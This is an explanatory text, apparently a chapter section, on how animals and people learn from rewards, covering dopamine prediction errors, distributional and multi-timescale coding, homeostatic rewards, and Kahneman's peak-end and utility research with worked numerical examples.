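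## What reward signals do animals and people learn from?

An animal foraging alone has no trainer or overseer to score it, so if it learns from rewards, its own nervous system has to produce them. Neuroscientists have looked for the learning signal mainly in the midbrain cells that release dopamine, a chemical that affects many other parts of the brain.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

In the 1980s, computer scientists developed temporal-difference (TD) learning, which lets an agent learn to predict its return without waiting for all the rewards to arrive. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the return from each state s. When it moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, it makes the update

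V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The expression in brackets is the reward prediction error. It is positive when things turn out better than the agent predicted and negative when they turn out worse.

Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets juice worth 1. It can't tell when the next tone will come, so its prediction before the tone stays at 0. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the errors are as follows.

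| Trial | Error at the tone | Error at the usual time of the juice | Value of the tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| After many trials | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| After many trials, but no juice comes | 0.9 | −1 | 0.5 |

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, argued that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. Unexpected juice made the cells fire faster. After training, they responded to the cue before the juice instead of the juice. Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, recorded the cells while monkeys were learning and found that the response to juice shrank as the juice became more predictable. The cells also responded when juice came at an unusual time, and fired less when it didn't come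 at the usual time. Schultz (2016) wrote in *Dopamine reward prediction error coding* that most midbrain dopamine neurons in humans, monkeys and rodents signal errors in reward prediction. The signal also seems to cause learning, since *Heads for learning, tails for memory* cites evidence that artificially activating the dopamine system during a stimulus can make an animal associate the stimulus with reward.

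The error and the reward are different quantities. In the fourth row of the table, the juice is still worth 1, but the error when it arrives is 0. A dopamine recording therefore does not measure pleasure, since juice that a monkey fully expects may taste as good as ever. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) separates the role of rewards in learning from the emotions they produce, which are difficult to study in animals.

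The error has the same formula as potential-based shaping, with the predictions V as the potential. If the predictions stay fixed, the sum of discounted errors therefore ranks policies exactly as the sum of discounted rewards does. For the trained monkey, the errors add up to 0.9 with juice and 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 without it, the same as the discounted rewards. But once the predictions are accurate for the animal's current behaviour, the average error is zero, like the advantages that MacGlashan and colleagues compared to a trainer's praise. So an animal can learn from prediction errors, but their total is a poor measure of how well it is doing.

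TD learning in this form includes all four commitments of the reward hypothesis. The reward is one number, the agent receives it one step at a time, and V is the expected discounted sum.

### More than an average

In standard TD learning, every dopamine cell should respond positively to rewards above the average and negatively to rewards below it. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*. They used recordings from the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain with many dopamine cells, in mice that received an unpredictable amount of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. A reward of 5 microlitres significantly raised firing in 13 of 40 cells and significantly lowered it in 10 others. In a single mouse, 6 of 16 cells showed the increase and 5 showed the decrease.

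In a second task, odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a reward. Some cells responded to the 50% odour almost as strongly as to the 90% one, while others responded more as they did to the 10% one. Of 31 cells, 10 were significantly "optimistic" and 9 "pessimistic", whereas chance alone would produce about 3 of either kind.

Dabney and colleagues explain the differences by giving each cell separate learning rates for positive and negative errors, α₊ and α₋. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 10 half the time and to nothing otherwise. A prediction V settles where α₊(10 − V) = α₋V, which gives V = 10α₊/(α₊ + α₋). This is 8 if α₊ is four times α₋, 5 if they are equal, and 2 if α₊ is a quarter of α₋. If the cue always leads to a reward of 5, all three predictions settle at 5. The set of predictions is therefore different for a gamble and a sure thing with the same average.

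The cells that amplified positive errors more also needed larger rewards before they responded positively, which also fits this explanation. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, report that they could closely reconstruct the actual reward distribution from the firing rates alone. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* describes a similar range of predictions in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex.

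The reward in this model is still a single number, but the animal predicts a distribution of future reward rather than only the average. It could use that distribution to avoid bad outcomes, or just to compute the average. The recordings don't show which, because the mice in these tasks weren't choosing between gambles. Artificial agents trained only to maximize their average score also do much better when they learn whole distributions, apparently because this improves how their neural networks represent situations. Distributional coding is therefore only weak evidence that an animal's goal is something other than an expected sum.

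### More than one discount factor

An agent with a single discount factor can't tell a small reward soon from a large one later. With γ = 0.5 per second, a reward of 1 after one second and a reward of 4 after three seconds both have a value of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, their values are 0.9 and about 2.9. An agent that keeps both predictions can work out the delay from their ratio, which is 1.8 for a reward one second away and about 5.8 for a reward three seconds away, whatever the size of the reward.

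To look for such predictions in the brain, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025, *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*) trained eight mice with four odours. Each odour signalled water after a different delay, from 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. They recorded 78 dopamine neurons in the VTA and analysed the 50 that met their criteria. Some cells responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while others responded gradually less as the delay grew. The discount factors that best fitted the cells averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Masset and colleagues could recover the delay that each odour signalled from the combined responses of all the cells.

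They also recorded dopamine cells as mice moved along a virtual corridor towards water. For the 43 cells recorded in both tasks, the discount factors estimated from the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45, so a cell's discount factor seems to be partly a property of the cell. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats, the time horizon also depends on where the dopamine arrives. It is longest in the lower part of the striatum, a major target of dopamine cells, and shortest in the upper outer part.

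Each cell fits the additive form well, discounting exponentially with its own discount factor. What the whole animal maximises depends on how the rest of the brain uses the cells' predictions. If it adds them with fixed weights, the animal's plans can change as time passes, as they did for the person choosing between films and piano practice. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, showed that many exponential discounters can together produce hyperbolic discounting, a pattern common in people and animals. But the brain may also use the predictions only as information about when rewards will come, as the simulated agents of Masset and colleagues did. In the mice, the cells' discount factors didn't correlate with discounting in behaviour, which the researchers estimated from how fast the mice licked before the water arrived.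 One therefore can't infer an animal's discount factor from its dopamine cells.

*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), a companion study in *Nature* by Margarida Sousa and colleagues, examined the delay and size of rewards together. The data include 43 identified neurons from six mice, 17 of them from one mouse. In *Many Possible Futures* (2025), the Champalimaud Foundation, where the team works, describes some cells as more "impatient" than others and, separately, some as more optimistic. Together, the cells encode how likely rewards of different sizes are at different delays. When rewards usually came late, the cells became more sensitive to delayed rewards, but the optimistic cells remained more optimistic than the pessimistic ones.

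Such a map lets an animal change its goal without relearning its predictions. In simulations, artificial agents with access to the map made better choices when rewards or internal needs changed. A hungry agent can give more weight to early rewards, and a sated one can wait for larger ones. But a map that records only the chance of each reward size at each delay doesn't show which rewards occur together. Suppose one animal has a 50% chance of getting 10 units of food both today and tomorrow, and otherwise gets nothing on either day. A second animal gets 10 units on just one of the two days, chosen by a coin toss. Each has a 50% chance of 10 units on each day, so their maps are the same, but only the first may starve. The missing information matters to anyone who doesn't value the total reward linearly.

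### Errors about sounds, movements and sequences

Dopamine cells also differ in what they respond to. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues recorded these cells in mice learning to associate a sound with a reward. Groups of cells differed in how they represented sounds, movements and rewards, and in which parts of the brain they sent signals to.

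This variety is compatible with a single reward. In 2024, Rachel Lee and colleagues proposed that each dopamine cell calculates its error from only some features of the situation. Suppose a mouse's prediction is the sum of a part based on sound and a part based on position. A tone raises the first part from 0 to 4 just as a wrong turn lowers the second from 3 to 2. With no reward or discounting, the two errors are +4 and −1. A researcher who recorded only one group of cells would see an error very different from the standard one, but the two errors add up to 3, which is the standard error.

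Other results are harder to explain with value alone. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, gave rats a reward and then a cue. A cue that follows food doesn't help a rat predict that food, so a learner that stores only values would be unlikely to connect the two. The rats still associated the cue with that particular reward, and some of these associations promoted responses to the reward while others suppressed them. When the researchers inhibited dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue, both kinds of association disappeared. Control tests ruled out that the cue had simply become unpleasant or easy to ignore. Seitz and colleagues conclude that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal. A 2025 review, *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information*,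 also considers learning beyond value.

If dopamine helps a rat learn which events follow which, then dopamine contributes to the rat's model of its environment. The rat can use such a model for any goal, whether or not the goal can be written as a sum of rewards.

Some dopamine signals may not involve reward. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum signalled how unexpected a movement was, given the sound, regardless of the value of the outcome. This kind of error strengthens whatever the animal does. For example, suppose a habit has a strength h between 0 and 1, and each repetition adds 0.1 × (1 − h). Starting from 0, ten repetitions raise h to about 0.65, whether or not they are rewarded.

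A system like this can preserve a good routine but can't find one, because it would strengthen a bad routine just as quickly. Some other process must first make the useful action common. Psychologists can distinguish habitual from goal-directed behaviour by making an outcome worthless or moving it. Abel and Ho explain that if a rat soon stops going to where the water used to be, that is evidence it was pursuing water and not just repeating a route. Behaviour that continues after the outcome has lost its value may have no current goal that a reward function could represent.

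### Looking back from the reward

TD learning predicts what will follow a cue. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed that animals instead look back from a reward and learn what usually came before it. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times, juice follows it 50 times, and juice never comes without the tone. The chance of juice after a tone is then 50%, and the chance that a tone came before the juice is 100%. If juice is also delivered 50 times without a tone, the chance of juice after a tone is still 50%, but the chance that a tone came before the juice falls to 50%, which makes the tone a less plausible cause of the juice.

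In one test, Jeong and colleagues gave untrained mice drops of sugar water at random times and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum. Standard TD learning predicts that the dopamine response will be largest at the beginning, when the mouse expects nothing, and then stay the same or shrink. Instead, the response grew with experience, as the retrospective theory predicts. A defender of TD learning could reply that an untrained mouse takes time to recognise the sounds and sensations that accompany a drop of sugar water.

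A TD learner can also respond to free juice, so the tone example isn't decisive either. Free juice makes the time between tones more valuable, so the arrival of a tone is a smaller improvement. Results with two kinds of reward are harder for the standard theory to explain. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* reports that weakening the link between one cue and its reward in rats reduced dopamine responses to that cue and its reward. If the rats tracked a single value for all rewards, free deliveries of one kind should make the background more valuable and reduce the response to every cue.

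The brain's wiring also provides direct evidence for TD learning. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that when researchers stimulated cells in the nucleus accumbens, dopamine neurons responded roughly as if they were calculating γ times the current value minus the previous value. During long stimulation, the response settled below zero, and more intense stimulation lowered it further. This is what the formula gives for a constant value V, since γV − V = −(1 − γ)V. But a circuit can do this calculation on signals that the animal learned by looking back, so the result doesn't refute retrospective learning.

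Neither theory determines what the animal wants. A rat that has identified the cause of a pellet still needs a reason to prefer pellets to an empty dish, and that reason could be a reward at each step or something else.

### Does learning need values?

Several researchers have proposed doing without values, partly because the evidence that the brain represents them is weaker than it once seemed. An agent can instead use a policy-gradient method, which directly makes actions that led to good results more probable. The agent doesn't need to store how much each action is worth.

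Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that this removes values from acting but not from learning. In a basic policy-gradient method, the size of each adjustment depends on the return that followed the action. That return is an estimate of the action's value, even if the agent discards it after the update. Replacing it with the immediate reward generally gives a worse policy. Suppose a rat has to press a lever, which earns 0, and then walk to a dish for food worth 1. If only the immediate reward counted, pressing the lever would never become more likely.

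The mistake is easy to miss because many experiments involve a single choice with an immediate result, such as which of two levers to press. In these tasks, the expected reward equals the value. A method that appears to work without values in these experiments may therefore need them when an action's consequences are delayed.

Fox and Loewenstein don't claim that animals must have values. The notion of value rests on the assumption that the animal is maximising an expected discounted sum of rewards in an MDP, and changing the algorithm doesn't remove that assumption. If the animal has some other goal, the usual notion of value may not even exist. A policy-gradient method can still work if the animal can judge how successful a whole sequence of actions was, without assigning credit to each action. The animal would then not need a reward at each step, but it would still need a score for the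 whole sequence. It would also have to remember the sequence until the end, whereas a TD learner can update after every step.

### Rewards from bodily needs

These theories explain how an animal learns from rewards, but not why juice is rewarding. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability* (2014), Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin derived rewards from the needs of the body. Each bodily quantity, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point. The drive D measures how far the body is from all its set points, and the reward for a step is the amount by which D falls:

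reward = D(before) − D(after).

For a single need, suppose the drive is the square of the deficit. Two units of food then have the following rewards.

| Deficit before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same food gives the animal with a deficit of 10 three times as much reward as the one with a deficit of 4, and it makes a full animal worse off. A Markov reward can express this only if the state includes the deficit as well as the animal's surroundings.

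Keramati and Gutkin combine several needs into one drive by raising each deviation to a power n, adding the results and taking the m-th root. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the squared deficit. If an animal is 4 units short of food and 6 units short of water, two units of food lower its drive from about 39.4 to 36.2, a reward of 3.2. The same food would give a reward of 12 if the animal were not thirsty. Thirst makes food less rewarding here because the shortage of water dominates the drive.

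Without discounting, these rewards telescope, leaving only the first drive minus the last. An animal that goes hungry for a week and then eats its fill gets the same total as one that eats at once and stays full. Discounting changes this. If the drives are D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, the return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

and collecting the terms for each drive gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

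The animal can't change D₀, so maximising the return means minimising the discounted sum of all later drives. With γ = 0.9, an animal with a drive of 16 that eats its fill on the first step and stays full has a return of 16. If its drive stays at 16 for two steps and it eats its fill on the third, its return is 0.81 × 16, or about 13.

The result depends on leaving γ out of the formula. If the reward were D(before) − γD(after), it would be pure potential-based shaping, and every policy would be equally good as long as the drive stayed bounded. Without the γ, the reward is lower by (1 − γ)D(after) at each step, and this penalty makes the animal care about its condition along the way.

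The penalty for getting hungry also removes any incentive to starve for the pleasure of eating. Letting the deficit grow from 2 to 4 gives a reward of −12, and bringing it back to 2 on the next step gives a discounted reward of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. If food were more rewarding to a hungry animal but getting hungry was not penalized, the best policy could be to get as hungry as possible before every meal.

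An animal may even get a higher return by overshooting a set point. Suppose an animal that isn't thirsty is about to make a journey that uses 4 units of water, and it can restore its balance afterwards. If it doesn't drink first, its drive is 0 before the journey, 16 at the end and then 0 again, which gives a return of −1.44. If it first drinks 2 units more than it needs, it gets an immediate reward of −4, but its drive is 4 before the journey, 4 at the end and then 0 again, which gives a higher return of −0.76.

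Keramati and Gutkin's drive is part of a model of behaviour, and nobody has measured it in the brain. The body registers nutrients too slowly to reward each mouthful, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate the benefit from taste. This helps explain why an animal may work for something sweet that contains no energy. But an animal that learns from an estimate can learn to pursue things that don't reduce its needs.

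### Separate values for food and water

If an animal learns a single value for each place, that value reflects the needs it had while learning. It could learn a different value for each combination of needs, but ten levels of hunger and ten of thirst would require 100 values per place. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose learning just two values per place, one for food and one for water, and weighting them by the animal's current needs.

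| Place | Food value | Water value | Total when hungry (weights 1 and 0.2) | Total when thirsty (weights 0.2 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 1 | 5.2 | 2 |
| Right | 1 | 4 | 1.8 | 4.2 |

An animal's preferences can change with its bodily needs, without new learning. For example, it may go left for food when hungry and right for water when thirsty. Robinson and Berridge reported in 2013 that rats which had learned to avoid a lever associated with disgustingly salty water approached it as soon as their bodies lacked salt, before they had tasted the salt in that state. A single stored value for the lever can't explain this, because the rats had experienced only bad results with it.

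The model of Millidge and colleagues also predicts that individual dopamine neurons should respond more to errors in predicting some kinds of reward than others. They found some support for this in earlier recordings from one monkey, in which some cells responded more to cues for food and others to cues for drinks. One animal is very little evidence, and the difference between cells could have other explanations.

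The animal learns the values separately, as with the vector rewards of Vamplew and colleagues, but its final choice can use a scalar because it adds the weighted values to get one number for each place.

The shortcut can also misvalue rewards, because the weights reflect only present needs. Suppose an animal with a food deficit of 4 units finds 6 units of food. If the drive is the squared deficit, eating the first two units gives a reward of 12, or 6 per unit, and valuing all the food at this rate gives 36. But the next two units are worth only 4 and the last two −4, so eating everything gives a total reward of 12. Keramati and Gutkin's theory avoids this mistake by updating the deficit after every mouthful, but it needs a larger state. Which method is better depends on how much an animal's needs change before it reaches the reward.

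### Goals people make up for themselves

People pursue goals that bodily needs can't directly explain, such as throwing balls into a bin from behind a line. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2025), Guy Davidson and colleagues asked people to invent single-player games in a virtual room with objects such as balls and blocks. The researchers translated each game into a short computer program that calculates a score from a record of play.

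For example, a game might award one point for each different colour of ball that ends up in the bin. If a player throws in a red ball, another red ball and then a blue one, the rewards are 1, 0 and 1. The second red ball earns nothing even though the throw may be identical to the first, so the state has to include the colours already in the bin. With five colours, the state has to distinguish 32 possible sets, even though the rule can be stated in one sentence.

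Abel and Ho note that this view agrees with the reward hypothesis while adding structure to the way people represent goals. Any program that scores a finished game defines a utility over histories, so the telescoping reward can always turn that utility into a sum. Programs have the advantage of letting people build new goals from familiar parts. For example, a player can add "without knocking over the blocks" to the ball game and then work out how to behave.

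Davidson and colleagues also trained a model to write new games. People who rated the results couldn't distinguish the model's games from human ones when both came from similar parts of the space of possible programs. This supports the idea that programs capture much of what makes an invented game seem natural to people. But a model of the games people produce isn't evidence that the brain runs such a program or sends its score to dopamine cells. The participants were also required to invent games with a score. People may have other goals, such as being a good friend, without ever having decided how to score them.

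## Do people's good and bad moments add up over time?

Most people can score pain more easily than something like friendship. A patient can rate their pain every minute during an examination, then rate the pain of the whole examination afterwards. If people judged experience additively, the overall rating would rise with the sum of the minute-by-minute ratings.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's *Back to Bentham?* (1997) distinguishes several meanings of "utility". Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels. Remembered utility is a person's later judgement of a whole episode, while total utility is the episode's worth based on how every moment felt. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, and is what most economists now mean by "utility".

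They illustrate the difference with a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters, and they have the same decision utility for him even though one of them hurts him.

### When an episode is worth the sum of its moments

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin derive total utility from three axioms:

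- Adding a neutral period, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, to an episode doesn't change its total utility.
- Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total utility raises the total for the whole episode.

Given a technical continuity condition, these axioms hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by the integral of v(instant utility) over time. An integral is the continuous version of a sum, and v is a function that never decreases and gives neutral moments a value of 0. The function is needed because a pain that someone rates 8 may be more than twice as bad as one she rates 4. It becomes unnecessary under a further axiom, that raising instant utility by the same amount for the same length of time in two episodes never changes which one is better.

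The third axiom resembles Koopmans' requirement that a shared first step leave preferences unchanged, but it also covers a shared last part. The first axiom rules out discounting, because it makes a pleasant minute worth the same whether a neutral minute comes before it, after it or not at all. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin defend this by saying that discounting reflects the viewpoint of someone deciding at a particular time, whereas an episode's total utility doesn't depend on when anyone evaluates it.

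The axioms would be implausible if they were about activities. Whether someone enjoys a strenuous walk more than a book in the afternoon depends on whether she spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. The theory avoids this problem by adding up how the moments feel, because the effects of the tennis are already part of how the walk feels. This is much like augmenting the state to include the walker's tiredness. But it makes the measurements demanding. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that it may be hard to find episodes that are fully independent of the person's other experiences and whose ratings capture everything relevant.

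### What people remember

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested whether people's choices follow the sum of their good and bad moments. In the short trial, 32 male students each held a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds as the water warmed to about 15 °C. Most found those extra seconds less painful but still unpleasant. Half the students did the long trial first.

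When the students had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one. Of the 21 students whose pain had clearly fallen during the last 30 seconds, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a replication without continuous pain ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

Suppose the pain is 8 for 60 seconds, and the long trial adds 30 seconds at 5.

| Trial | Sum of pain | Worst moment | Last moment | Average of worst and last |
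|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 480 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Long | 630 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |

The long trial contains all the pain of the short trial and more, so its total pain is larger on any pain scale. But the average of its worst and last moments is lower. Under the peak-end rule, this average predicts how people remember an episode. The rule implies duration neglect, meaning that an episode's length has little or no effect of its own on how people remember it.

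Film clips gave similar results. In experiments by Fredrickson and Kahneman, people continuously rated how they felt while watching eight pleasant clips and eight unpleasant ones, such as footage of an amputation. Each clip lasted about 45 seconds for some viewers and about two minutes for others. The peak-end average had a mean correlation with overall ratings of 0.77 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. Once the researchers controlled for that average, the correlations between duration and overall ratings were 0.06 and −0.02, respectively.

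Redelmeier and Kahneman then studied patients having a colonoscopy, a bowel examination that lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. The patients' overall ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average and only 0.03 with duration. The pattern doesn't seem to come from rating the pain every minute. For 53 patients who didn't give these ratings, an observer's estimates of their worst and last pain had a correlation of 0.71 with their later ratings.

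These patients' examinations differed in many ways, so a randomised trial was a better test. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier and colleagues, 2003) reports a trial with 682 patients. For a random half, the doctor left the instrument in place for about a minute after finishing the examination. This was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what came before. The researchers hoped that a better memory of the examination would make patients more willing to return. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that the extra minute significantly improved patients' overall evaluations.

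Later research supports duration neglect more clearly than it supports the special role of the peak and the end. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 estimates and found an average correlation of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66) between the peak-end score and the overall evaluation, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The plain average of all the moments correlated about as strongly with the overall evaluation, while duration had essentially no effect. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of a demanding mental task, the average, the peak and the end each helped predict how much effort and discomfort people remembered, but the total did not.

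People may judge whole days differently. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study of three national samples in which the average feeling over the day, weighted by how long each activity lasted, best predicted how people rated the day, and the end of the day hardly mattered. Because days are about the same length, this average ranks them in nearly the same order as a sum would. The paper also cites evidence that the peak and end of an event lose some of their influence after three to seven weeks, when people rely more on general knowledge about the event.

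### Should memory or experience be the goal?

A reward can represent either one. To reproduce the peak-end score, the state needs to include the current pain and the worst pain so far. Without discounting, the agent can then receive a single reward at the end, equal to minus the average of the two, which is −8 for the short trial and −6.5 for the long one. In the long trial, the telescoping reward would instead be −8 for the first second, 0 for each of the next 59, and +1.5 when the pain falls to 5.

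If the state leaves out the past, no Markov reward can produce this ranking. Thirty seconds of pain at intensity 5 ranks below no pain, but after a minute at intensity 8, those same thirty seconds rank above stopping. The earlier pain reverses the preference about what comes next, which violates the memorylessness axiom.

Few people would adopt the peak-end score as a goal if they saw what it implied. An hour of pain at 8 followed by one second at 4 has a peak-end score of 6, so it counts as better than a minute at 8, which scores 8. In unpublished experiments, most people favoured the long trial when they judged written descriptions of a long and a short trial one at a time, but people who compared the descriptions side by side almost always chose the short one. The students in the cold-water experiment also took their hands out as soon as they could, and none mentioned any benefit that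 might have justified the extra pain. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the students chose the long trial by mistake, because they trusted their memories.

Memories still matter, even if the goal is to have better experiences. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin count a safari and the later evenings of showing slides and telling stories as a single extended outcome, so the pleasure of remembering is part of the total. The extra 30 seconds in the example add 150 units of pain, but the additive view would still favour the longer procedure if the better memory spared a patient 200 units of dread before the next examination. The remembered rating would matter only because it affects how the patient feels later.

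This doesn't tell a doctor which preference to follow. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, but that most patients who had experienced both procedures would choose the longer one. People usually give more weight to a choice based on experience, but here the experience misleads the patient.

### Habit, anticipation and reference points

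Past consumption can change both how a moment feels and how someone remembers it. Many economic models include this effect of habit. For example, a coffee drinker's pleasure each day might be the amount she drinks minus half of what she drank the day before.

| Cups on four successive days | Pleasure each day | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 7 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 1, 0.5, 0 | 5.5 |

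She drinks ten cups in both cases but enjoys them more if the amount rises. No fixed reward per cup can explain this without discounting, but a Markov reward can if the state includes yesterday's coffee. Planning with that state is harder for her, because people are poor at predicting their own habits. In two experiments that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin cite, participants couldn't predict how their taste for ice cream, yogurt or music would change as they ate or heard it repeatedly over a week.

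Expecting an event can also affect how someone feels now. Suppose a visit to the dentist causes 10 units of pain, and each day of waiting causes 2 units of dread. With γ = 0.9 and no dread, going in three days is better than going today, because the discounted pain is 7.3 instead of 10. With dread, the total for waiting is 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + 7.29, or about 12.7, so going today is better. The reward is Markov if the state includes the date of the appointment. But if the patient can still cancel, her dread may depend on how likely she thinks she is to go. It then depends on her own policy, as Ann's guilt did when Bob knew how she would choose.

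People also judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, such as their current income. Suppose a worker cares only about changes in her pay. A rise from 50 to 60 is worth +10 and a later cut back to 50 is worth −10, for a total of 0, whether the higher pay lasted a week or ten years. If losses count double, the total is −10, which is worse than if she had never had the rise. Either goal is easy to represent, because the state only has to include her previous pay. But both are doubtful as goals because they ignore the time she spent with more money.

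Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin think people often make this kind of mistake when they imagine other lives. Someone judging how a paraplegic person feels may think of the accident instead of the years of living with its effects, and so underestimate how well people adapt.

### Preferences that reverse as time passes

In these examples, adding the right facts to the state restores a consistent goal. Hyperbolic discounting is harder to repair. It gives a reward of A received after D days a present value of A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. With k = 1, a choice between 10 units one day and 15 the next looks like this:

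| Days until the smaller reward | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.25 |

Someone can take a reward of 10 on one day or 15 the day after. Ten days ahead, she plans to wait for the 15, but when the day comes, she takes the 10. Exponential discounting never produces this reversal, because the ratio between the two values stays the same as the day approaches. With a daily discount factor of γ = 0.6, the rewards are worth 10 and 9 on the day itself and 6 and 5.4 the day before, so the smaller reward is always worth more.

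The reversal violates Koopmans' requirement about a shared first step. Adding one uneventful day before both options turns her preference for the 10 into a tie, and adding two makes her prefer the 15. Temporal indifference fails too, because the first added day multiplies the value of the 10 by 1/2 and the value of the 15 by 2/3.

A group of exponential discounters can behave the same way even though no member ever changes its mind. Suppose one member has a discount factor of 0.1 and another has 0.9, and they decide by averaging the values they assign to each option.

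| Options | Impatient member | Patient member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 today | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 tomorrow | 1.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 tomorrow | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 15 the day after tomorrow | 0.15 | 12.15 | 6.15 |

The impatient member always prefers the 10 and the patient member always prefers the 15. When a reward is available today, the impatient member has the stronger preference. When both rewards are further away, the impatient member hardly values either, so the patient member decides. If many members have discount factors γ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward D days away is the integral of γ^D over γ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(1 + D). The averaged predictions of dopamine neurons could have the same form.

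A hyperbolic curve doesn't have to lead to inconsistent choices. Suppose someone doesn't discount, but doesn't know the daily chance that an offer will stay open. If she starts out considering every chance between 0 and 1 equally likely, the probability that an offer lasts D days is 1/(1 + D). She therefore takes 10 today over 15 tomorrow, but prefers 15 in eleven days to 10 in ten days. If the offers are still open after ten days, she has learned that they are fairly safe. The chance that the 15 will last one more day is now 11/12, so waiting has an expected value of 13.75, which is more than 10, and she keeps to her plan. Her goal is an ordinary undiscounted sum, and the curve comes from her uncertainty about the environment.

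### Mistakes and goals

Bowling and colleagues respond to the evidence that people's choices violate the axioms by arguing that people can pursue coherent goals badly. Someone who plans to save money and then spends it may still have a consistent goal of saving.

This reply works well for the cold-water experiment, where people choose differently once they see the two trials side by side. It also works for many hyperbolic discounters, since someone who locks her savings away in advance evidently regards her later choice as the mistake. But the reply needs some test like these for what counts as a mistake. If every choice that violated the axioms counted as one, no choice could ever be evidence that people have goals that don't fit the axioms. A preference that people keep after they understand its consequences is a more serious challenge.

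In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman (1991) compares two lives with the same total of momentary well-being. One begins with deprivation and struggle and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better. He doesn't insist that they are right, but he argues that their judgement is reasonable and that an additive view would exclude it from the start.

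The coffee drinker's habit can't explain this preference, because she got more total enjoyment from the rising sequence, while Velleman's two lives have equal totals. In *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, Dorsey (2015) also finds the preference for improving lives plausible, but asks what explains it before drawing conclusions about what is good for people.

One explanation, suggested by the philosopher Michael Slote, is that later years count for more. Velleman disagrees. He suspects that a politician choosing between ten years of success in his thirties and ten in his fifties would have no preference if he knew nothing else about the two lives. But the politician would care whether the success came after a long climb or before a fall.

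In Velleman's view, even the full pattern of good and bad times doesn't determine how good a life is. Suppose the politician struggles for two decades with a well-being of 2, then has a decade at 8. In one version he wins high office, and in the other he wins the lottery and retires. Any formula that uses only the numbers 2, 2 and 8 must give both lives the same value, however it weights them. But the struggle pays off in the first life and turns out to be unnecessary in the second. Velleman thinks people want to learn from their misfortunes because doing so gives the misfortunes a purpose. An equally useful lesson from a book wouldn't do that.

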